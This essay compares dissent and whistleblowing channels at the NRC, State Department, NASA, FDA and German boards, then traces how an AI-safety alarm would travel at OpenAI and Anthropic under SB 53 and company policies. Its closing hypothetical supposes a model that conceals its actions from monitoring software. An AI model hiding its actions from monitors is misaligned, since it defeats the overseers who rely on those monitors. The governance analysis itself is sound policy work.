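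The managers may have been right about the danger. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC made American plants reassess their earthquake risks, and in 2019 it concluded that Diablo Canyon needed no further action. That conclusion does not settle Peck's narrower argument that the company had to prove the plant met its licence before continuing to run it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* alleges that the agency responded with "harassment, intimidation, and investigation" to the Diablo Canyon inspector and to a colleague who had warned about flooding at another plant. The group says that investigators never found wrongdoing by either man, but that both faced serious barriers in their careers.

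### What happened to other NRC dissenters

Many people who filed non-concurrences believed doing so had harmed them. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports an internal survey in which 75 per cent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work and 25 per cent thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32 per cent said managers had fully considered their views. An NRC spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed an objection that January and kept his post.

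The survey reached few people, and it measured what they believed. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the agency's own study of reprisals. According to the study, the inspector general confirmed that several employees' ratings had fallen after they filed, but could not show that the filing was the reason. Whether or not reprisals occur, fear of them deters some people. In a 2015 staff survey, about 15 per cent said they would not use the procedures, and 82 per cent of those, or about one respondent in eight, gave negative consequences as the reason. But the share of staff who thought it safe to speak up at the NRC had risen to 77 per cent, from 45 per cent in 1998.

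Chase and Hopkins report in *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings* that seven engineers went outside these procedures in 2016 and publicly petitioned the NRC to make plants fix a flaw in their backup power or shut down. Exelon, a large operator, quickly fixed its plants, but the agency gave most others until late 2018 to devise voluntary solutions. An internal audit found that none of the 38 public petitions filed between 2013 and 2016 had led to a safety fix.

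Chase and Hopkins also describe how NRC staff, after two years of study, ordered Exelon to prove that certain safety valves would work. Exelon appealed to the executive director, who overturned the order in 2016, and the agency said the issue had "minimal safety significance". The same official therefore hears most dissenters' final appeals and appeals from the companies the NRC regulates. He is not independent of the agency's relations with industry, though he may weigh both kinds of appeal fairly.

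In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target times to 11–15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11–21 for a differing opinion. Congress had told it to keep the effect of dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to the safety issue, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended much the same. Staff now rank each case by its importance for safety and do not reopen issues the agency has already dealt with.

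A faster answer is more useful because it can arrive before the decision is made. In two trials, the agency finished non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days. But dissenters and managers often disagree about how dangerous something is, as they did at Diablo Canyon. If the people who rank a case share the managers' view, a serious warning may get only a brief review.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

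The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy internally. The rules in its *Dissent Channel* (1998) promise "serious, high-level review and response". An employee sends a message to the policy planning staff, who advise the secretary of state. The staff acknowledge it within two working days, circulate it to senior officials and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The disputed policy stays in force meanwhile. The rules forbid reprisals, and the department does not normally publish the messages.

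Diplomats usually send only a handful of dissent messages a year, most from one person or a small group. But in June 2016, 51 officials signed a memo urging military strikes against the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but the policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 signed a memo against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". Courts soon blocked the ban, and the president later issued a narrower version.

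Both memos leaked. Senior officials already knew the arguments, so they mainly learned from the signatures how many diplomats disagreed. Presidents had publicly committed to both policies, and the official required to reply to the diplomats could not reverse either one alone.

In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. The next day the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States, but officials had been planning these for weeks. Kabul fell a month later. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had read the message and replied to it. The channel delivered an accurate warning to the right person in time for some action, but the public record does not show that it changed the plan.

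At the start of 2026, The Foreign Service Journal (2026) still described the State Department's Dissent Channel as open only for policy concerns. The department exempts messages sent through the channel from the review that employees' public statements must pass.

### NASA after Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage. Investigators concluded that the shuttle programme's managers had too much control over safety as well as cost and schedule, and recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

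NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who report to the agency's head through their own chain of command. The projects they check do not fund them. A project manager needs the relevant authority's agreement for any exception to a technical requirement.

Any NASA team member can lodge a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. Managers must record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the administrator. The process has no fixed deadline. NASA tries to settle the matter before anyone acts, but a project manager in dispute with a technical authority may proceed at risk after informing the next level of that authority.

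In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because parts of the fuel tank could still shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, but that shows little about whether the risk was acceptable. The dissent did not end Scolese's career, and he later served as NASA's acting administrator.

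In February 2009, by contrast, managers postponed a shuttle launch after a meeting that lasted most of a day. A valve had cracked on an earlier flight, and engineers and safety officials were not satisfied that the next shuttle could survive a similar failure. The shuttle flew in March after more tests. The engineers prevailed in open discussion, without a formal dissent. They had an advantage most dissenters lack, because NASA expected the project to prove the shuttle safe before it would approve the launch.

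NASA does not appear to have measured how often dissent changes a decision. Harrison compared agencies and found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration all judged their dissent procedures only through staff surveys.

### The dispute over eteplirsen

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. The main trial had only 12 patients. In a later study, the drug raised average levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein these patients lack, from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal.

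Ellis Unger, who headed the office reviewing the drug, thought such a small rise was unlikely to help anyone. Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, thought the rise was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is the legal test for early approval. Outside advisers had voted 7 to 6 against her view.

Woodcock decided in July to approve eteplirsen, and Unger appealed within days. Under the FDA's procedure, a board from outside the drug centre reviews such a dispute and advises the commissioner, who heads the agency. The board's chair, Luciana Borio, agreed with Unger about the evidence and criticised how early Woodcock had become involved. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the dispute documents. Unger remained a senior official for several years.

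Califf had the full case against the drug from people with the expertise to make it, so ignorance does not explain this outcome. He may have trusted an experienced colleague too much. Woodcock and Unger also disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept when patients have a fatal disease and no good alternative, and more data from the same small studies would not have settled that. The FDA required a further trial to confirm a benefit, and that trial missed its original 2021 deadline.

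The appeal delayed the approval by about two months but did not change the decision. Publishing the file may have mattered more to people outside the agency. Within weeks Anthem, a large health insurer, declined to cover the drug because it considered the benefit unproven. Anthem could have reached that view from the earlier advisory meeting, but the file showed that senior FDA scientists shared it.

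### Employees with votes

Employee directors sit on the oversight body, so they don't depend on anyone answering a memo. In Germany, companies with more than 500 employees must generally give staff a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Those with more than 2,000 must give them half, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, can break ties.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used a German reform to test what employee directors do. Before August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats. The reform removed this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. The study compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages, and companies with them invested at least as much as those without.

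A later review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), concluded that employee representation has zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian workers earned more at companies with employee directors, but attributed the difference to the companies' size and unions. These results count against the fear that employee directors would raise pay at the company's expense. They may also mean that employee directors change little when they hold a minority of votes.

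Studies of employee directors have mostly measured pay, job security, investment and profit, so they do not show how often these directors bring safety warnings to the board. Some indirect evidence suggests that they improve the board's information. Fauver and Fuerst (2006) found that moderate employee representation raised the value of German companies in industries that need close coordination, and suggested that staff bring first-hand knowledge of operations. However, other differences between the companies could explain the higher values.

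Volkswagen's experience suggests that giving employees board seats may not be enough to bring wrongdoing to light. Employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board while engineers were fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015, and there is no public evidence that an employee director had raised it. These directors may not have known about it. If they had, they would have faced a conflict of interest, because the people who elected them depended on selling the cars. Staff at an AI company could have similar interests, as many at OpenAI did when a share sale was pending in 2023.

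### Which features change decisions

| Procedure | Written reply | Reviewer outside the chain of command | Power to halt | Publication | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Yes | No | Only if the signer sends the draft back | Possible; the agency consults the dissenter | Policy forbids reprisal |
| NRC differing opinion | Yes, with reasons | Usually on the panel, but not the decider | No | Possible after the case closes, if the dissenter asks | Policy forbids reprisal; inspector general can investigate |
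| Dissent Channel | Yes | Separate policy staff, under the same secretary | No | Not normally | Rules forbid reprisal |
| NASA | Yes | Yes, technical authorities | Partial; they can refuse exceptions | Not normally | Separate reporting line and funding for technical authorities |
| FDA scientific dispute | Yes | Advisory board from outside the drug centre | No formal veto; the eteplirsen approval waited | Yes, for eteplirsen | Policy forbids retaliation |
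| German employee directors | No | They are members of the overseer | Only with enough other votes | No; board business is confidential | Law forbids penalising them for their role |

None of these agencies seems to have counted outcomes, so the evidence that any feature changes decisions comes from individual cases. The strongest case for a power to halt comes from NASA, where a launch needed approval and was postponed in 2009 because of doubts. An independent reviewer can find errors that the responsible office missed, as the NRC panel did in Washington State, but the deciding official can still reject the findings.

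A duty to reply in writing reliably produces replies, but in both the Dissent Channel and the Peck case, officials gave their reasons and continued as before. Written reasons still have some value because an appeal or a later inquiry then has something specific to examine. Publication can influence people outside the agency, but the NRC engineers' public petition did not bring the immediate order they wanted. Protection from retaliation affects whether anyone files at all, and the NRC surveys suggest that a written ban on reprisals does not convince everyone that filing is safe.

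### Whether formal channels absorb dissent

Critics argue that a formal channel can make an organisation look open while keeping dissenters occupied and quiet. In *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011), a history of the Dissent Channel, Gurman argues that the State Department used the channel largely to contain dissent and discourage leaks. The NRC's directive gives this concern some support, because dissenters may share the file of an open case only with people who need to know, and those who lose must still carry out the disputed decision.

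Harrison found that people who filed dissents at the NRC mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the officials who decided the cases worried about the time they took. Senior managers and others he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to have them, but it means the agency could consider them a success without acting on any warning.

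Defenders can reply that few formal cases should succeed, because managers have already accepted the most persuasive objections. Suppose staff raise 100 objections, and managers informally accept 30 and persuade 60 of the critics to withdraw. If the other 10 become formal cases and one succeeds, the formal success rate is 10 per cent, although 31 of the 100 objections changed something. The prospect of a formal case may even make managers listen earlier. But Harrison notes that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle informally.

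A formal channel can also leave other routes open. Under the NRC's directive, employees who file keep their right to go to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. Absorption is a greater danger where an employee who goes outside risks dismissal, or where the answer comes after the decision has taken effect. An agency could test for it by recording its plans before each objection and its actions afterwards.

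## Channels and rules for dissent about AI safety

At the start of 2024, an engineer at an AI company who thought a release was dangerous had few formal ways to report the concern outside the management chain. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety body that can overrule or replace people at the top, California law protects some of their staff, and outside evaluators have begun working inside both companies. These arrangements differ in who receives a report, whether anyone must reply to the person who made it, and whether the executive whose decision is in dispute sees the report.

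### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, so the chief executive helped to review his own decisions. He left that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which previously could only make recommendations, gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that it could halt the release of any system it found unsafe.

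OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on executives for much of its information. OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee may consult outside experts, but OpenAI's announcements don't mention any staff who work for it rather than for management.

There is also no public record of the committee stopping a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether executives fix problems before the committee has to act, which would be a success, or whether the committee accepts what executives tell it.

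### What the attorneys general granted and refused

OpenAI gave the committee these powers and could at first take them away. That became harder in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. Both officials supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI's business.

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined economists and law professors in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a restructuring plan that would end the charity's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, after talks with both offices. The letter was not the only pressure on OpenAI, because Delaware had begun its review earlier and Musk was suing over the same plan. Some critics wanted further changes. A coalition of Californian charities asked for OpenAI's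 charitable assets to go to an independent organisation, and some former staff wanted to keep the company's caps on investors' profits.

The main conditions on safety were these:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
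- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see the directors' papers.

The rule about the mission could lower the threshold for acting on an alarm. In the earlier example of a product launch, the threshold for delay was a 10 per cent probability of danger. If lost profit makes up half the losses from delay, and directors may not count it, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. They can still count the benefits that users lose by waiting.

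The attorneys general let OpenAI end the profit caps, and the foundation kept its assets, mainly a stake of about 26 per cent in the company. They also accepted two boards that, at the time of the agreement, had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's. Delaware required a second foundation-only director within a year. Three of the committee's four members therefore helped to direct the company whose releases they reviewed, which gives them earlier decisions to defend. None of the main conditions gives employees a way to reach the committee or requires it to answer them.

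### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

Employees' reports go through OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which the company revised that January. It covers employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI, and it treats misconduct differently from AI safety concerns.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, retaliation, intentional breach of an AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards, gaps in testing |
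| Who receives it | A manager, human resources, legal staff, Compliance or an anonymous line | Colleagues and managers first; then Compliance or the anonymous line |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before OpenAI assigns the case | None specified |
| What follows | An investigation of credible allegations | A review with subject-matter experts, which OpenAI does not regard as a formal investigation |
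| Answer | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Board | OpenAI may notify the Audit Committee | Compliance may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee |

Compliance's task is to find out whether the right people are deciding if a model is safe, and whether they have enough information. It does not have to judge the model's safety itself. If it concludes that the right people are deciding with enough information, the policy lets it close the case without written reasons. This resembles the business judgment rule and makes some sense, because Compliance staff are probably no better placed than judges to assess a technical risk. But a reporter who believes that well-informed executives are making a dangerous choice gets no ruling on whether it is dangerous.

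The two tracks also give employees an incentive to accuse colleagues of misconduct. An engineer who alleges that colleagues deliberately skipped a required test can expect an investigator and an update within a month. If she reports that they honestly misread the test result, she gets neither, though the danger may be just as great.

The executive in question may or may not see a safety report. OpenAI promises to share a reporter's information only with people who need it, and it can keep the reporter anonymous. But Compliance may send a concern to "senior leadership", and the people it consults could easily include an executive in charge of a launch.

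The policy prohibits retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Without some such exception, nobody who had raised a concern could receive a bad review. But the exception could also allow the low ratings that managers in Burris's studies gave to employees who challenged them. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that American employees usually cannot enforce internal policies in court. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally brought more than 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so that figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier.

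OpenAI's policy always allows staff to report to a public authority, including regulators, the police and Congress, without telling the company. It does not extend this freedom to reports to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who shares a concern with an evaluator therefore has to rely on other rules, which matters after the dismissals of October 2026.

### Anthropic's Trust and Google's councils

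Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over who sits on the company's board, but not over releases. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a public share sale. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it explained that the trustees also advise the board and leadership on reducing the risks of AI. By the reasoning of Adams and Ferreira's model, this advisory role gives the Trust a better chance of receiving information than a body that only appoints directors.

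loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the position just before the filing. The board had seven seats, of which the Trust filled four. One of the four was vacant. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, while Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held the seats that shareholders fill. If the board split three against three, the chief executive could break the tie. As long as the vacancy lasted, the Trust's directors could therefore lose a vote to the executive they were meant to check, even if all three agreed.

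The new share structure gives the founders a counterweight to the Trust, because a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees will get shares that vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, employees could protect the Trust in a dispute with the founders by refusing their votes, which is leverage that no petition gives them. They could equally help the founders defeat the Trust, as OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat his board in 2023.

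Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust's choice of directors gives this view some support. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and when Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed his experience of bringing medicines safely through regulation. That experience is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready, but it would not help him judge whether an alignment test was sound.

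Anthropic's directors also have different duties from OpenAI's. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. On safety, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described Anthropic's filing as giving the company "wiggle room". Delaware law lets shareholders sue over this balance, and in a listed company a group with shares worth $2 million can do so. Some employees could probably meet that test, but a court would uphold almost any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors.

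No published document gives Anthropic staff a way to take concerns to the trustees. The October 2024 version of the company's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer could go to one or more directors. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. Anthropic gave the job to co-founder Jared Kaplan. The company has revised the policy several times since, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to governance and review, so some of these details may now differ.

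Google DeepMind has no equivalent of either body. It is part of Alphabet, and the councils that review its most capable models consist of the company's own executives and staff. Employees can use Alphabet's general ethics helpline. Alphabet's board can overrule anyone, but it oversees a very large company in which an AI release is one matter among many. Of the three developers, Google therefore gives safety researchers the least direct route to an outside director.

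### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

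The act covers some warnings about lawful products, which probably put directors under little pressure in Delaware. But it leaves out many people who might notice a danger. It covers a safety tester, but probably not a salesperson who sees a customer misuse a model, or a contractor.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They must send an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This quarterly sharing excludes any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. If the employee alleges only that an executive made a dangerous mistake, the exclusion may not apply, and the executive would then receive the report.

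An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This burden of proof considerably helps an employee whose employer cites another reason.

| Law | Whom it protects | Answer to the reporter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
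| SB 53, California | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Monthly updates from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Has no whistleblower provisions of its own; the state's general labour law applies | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Whistleblower directive, European Union | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Acknowledgement within 7 days; normally a substantive reply within 3 months | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
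| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, United States | Employees and contractors who report AI dangers or breaches | None | Bill introduced in May 2025; no report that either chamber has passed it |

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's act in one way, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

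In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act. Officials can use it to ask questions without learning who sent the report. This could reduce the disadvantage of anonymous reports in company investigations. The EU's whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the press. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the conditions, such as when the public is in imminent danger or when the company or authority fails to act in time.

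The American bill would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these protections away. Senators from both parties introduced it, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

There is little record of anyone using these laws. California's attorney general does not have to publish annual figures on reports until 2027, and the European tool is confidential. The best-documented complaint by AI insiders to a regulator came earlier, in July 2024. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its staff from speaking about the technology's risks. They used a long-established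 rule against silencing people who report to the SEC. No known public enforcement action followed. The new laws may also lead companies to treat people who report concerns better, which might not appear in any public record.

Company policies have at least moved in the same direction. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI revised its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and connects both changes to the protections in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. But AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

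### Outside evaluators as a second source

An outside evaluator can tell directors things management has not chosen to tell them. METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest example so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

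The evaluators found a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it believed. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that the factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. This small difference mattered because Anthropic had a safety threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

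METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). Depending on a company for access has so far not stopped METR from criticising it. The soft capture that Gautier and Agrell describe remains a danger, and it is greatest when access is narrow. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

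METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. Readers outside the company have to trust METR's judgement. Directors could ask to see the full version, so the redactions need not reduce the report's value to them.

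A second source can raise the directors' estimate of the danger well above what either source would alone. In the earlier example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of three raised the estimate only from 1 to 2.9 per cent. Suppose an evaluator correctly classifies 90 per cent of dangerous products and 90 per cent of safe ones, so that a finding of danger has a likelihood ratio of nine. That finding alone would raise the estimate from 1 to 8.3 per cent, still below the threshold for delay. The alarm and the finding together would raise it to 21 per cent, provided that the evaluator is not just repeating what the same engineer said in an interview.

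Routine interviews, like random reviews, could also protect the people who speak. When evaluators interview fifteen people, a manager who reads a critical finding cannot easily tell who prompted it, unless only one or two of them knew about the problem.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have "employee-like access", and that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Altman had promised employee-level access at OpenAI on 12 September, but the access that followed was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research will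 have six people at OpenAI for four months, with limited access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy a separate commitment OpenAI made to the White House. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the agreement lets its staff publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. This is valuable even if their access is limited, because a director who reads their findings will at least know what they were not allowed to examine.

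Google has gone less far in public, though it took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the report.

Timing limits how much evaluators can help a director who faces a release next week. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the review covered. An evaluator already working at the company when a warning comes in could respond much faster, but only if someone is allowed to ask for the evaluator's view.

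### One alarm, followed through two companies

Suppose an engineer tests a model that is due for release in three weeks and finds that it sometimes conceals its actions from the software that monitors it. Her job is to assess such risks, so SB 53 covers her if she reasonably believes the danger could be catastrophic. At OpenAI, her alarm would take roughly this path:

1. She tells her manager and the launch team, as company policy prefers. They think her test is flawed. The alarm stops here if she accepts that or is afraid to go further.
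2. She reports through the anonymous line, and Compliance consults subject-matter experts. If few people have seen the test, colleagues may guess who she is. If the experts are the ones who approved the launch, she may simply get their earlier answer again.
3. Compliance can decide that the right people have enough information. It then tells her that the review is over, and nobody has ruled on whether the model is safe.
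4. Otherwise it may send the concern to senior leadership or to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff who assess severe risks. The group recommends and executives decide, so the alarm can end with the person whose launch it threatens.
5. Compliance may instead take it to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release. The committee will also hear management's briefing. It has no published duty to vote on her concern or to reply.

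At Anthropic, under the 2024 reporting rules, the obstacles come in different places:

1. She raises the problem with her manager, with the same risks as at OpenAI.
2. She reports anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That route was for breaches of the safety policy. If the release complies with the policy and she thinks it dangerous anyway, she has no breach to report and must use the general channel that SB 53 requires.
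3. The officer investigates. Under the same policy, he and the chief executive also made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, so he could be reviewing his own judgement. Unless she accuses him personally, her report need not go straight to a director.
4. The board hears of it if the officer considers the case substantial. He could report it accurately, but in a summary of trends one engineer's test result may become a line about monitoring.
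5. The Trust may hear of it from the board or from management. It can give advice, or replace directors who ignore the danger, but it has no stated power to stop a release. New directors would need time to understand the case, and three weeks is not long.

Each stage is useful because it filters out mistaken alarms. Suppose three people or groups screen an alarm in turn, and each passes on 80 per cent of true alarms and 30 per cent of false ones. Only 2.7 per cent of false alarms then reach the overseer. A true alarm is about 19 times as likely to get through as a false one, so any alarm that arrives deserves serious attention. But the overseer never hears 49 per cent of the true alarms, so a committee could be impressed by every alarm it receives and still miss about half of the real dangers.

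California's deadlines may come too late to help the engineer. She is entitled to an update within a month, and directors to a report within the quarter, but the model comes out in three weeks. Neither company has published a rule requiring it to delay a release until someone has answered her.

An employee at either company could go to California's attorney general on the first day, and the law would protect her. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million for a breach of the act, but gives the office no express power to halt a release. At OpenAI, the office can also ask whether the company is keeping the promises it made in October 2025, including a promise that its directors will put the mission first on questions of safety.
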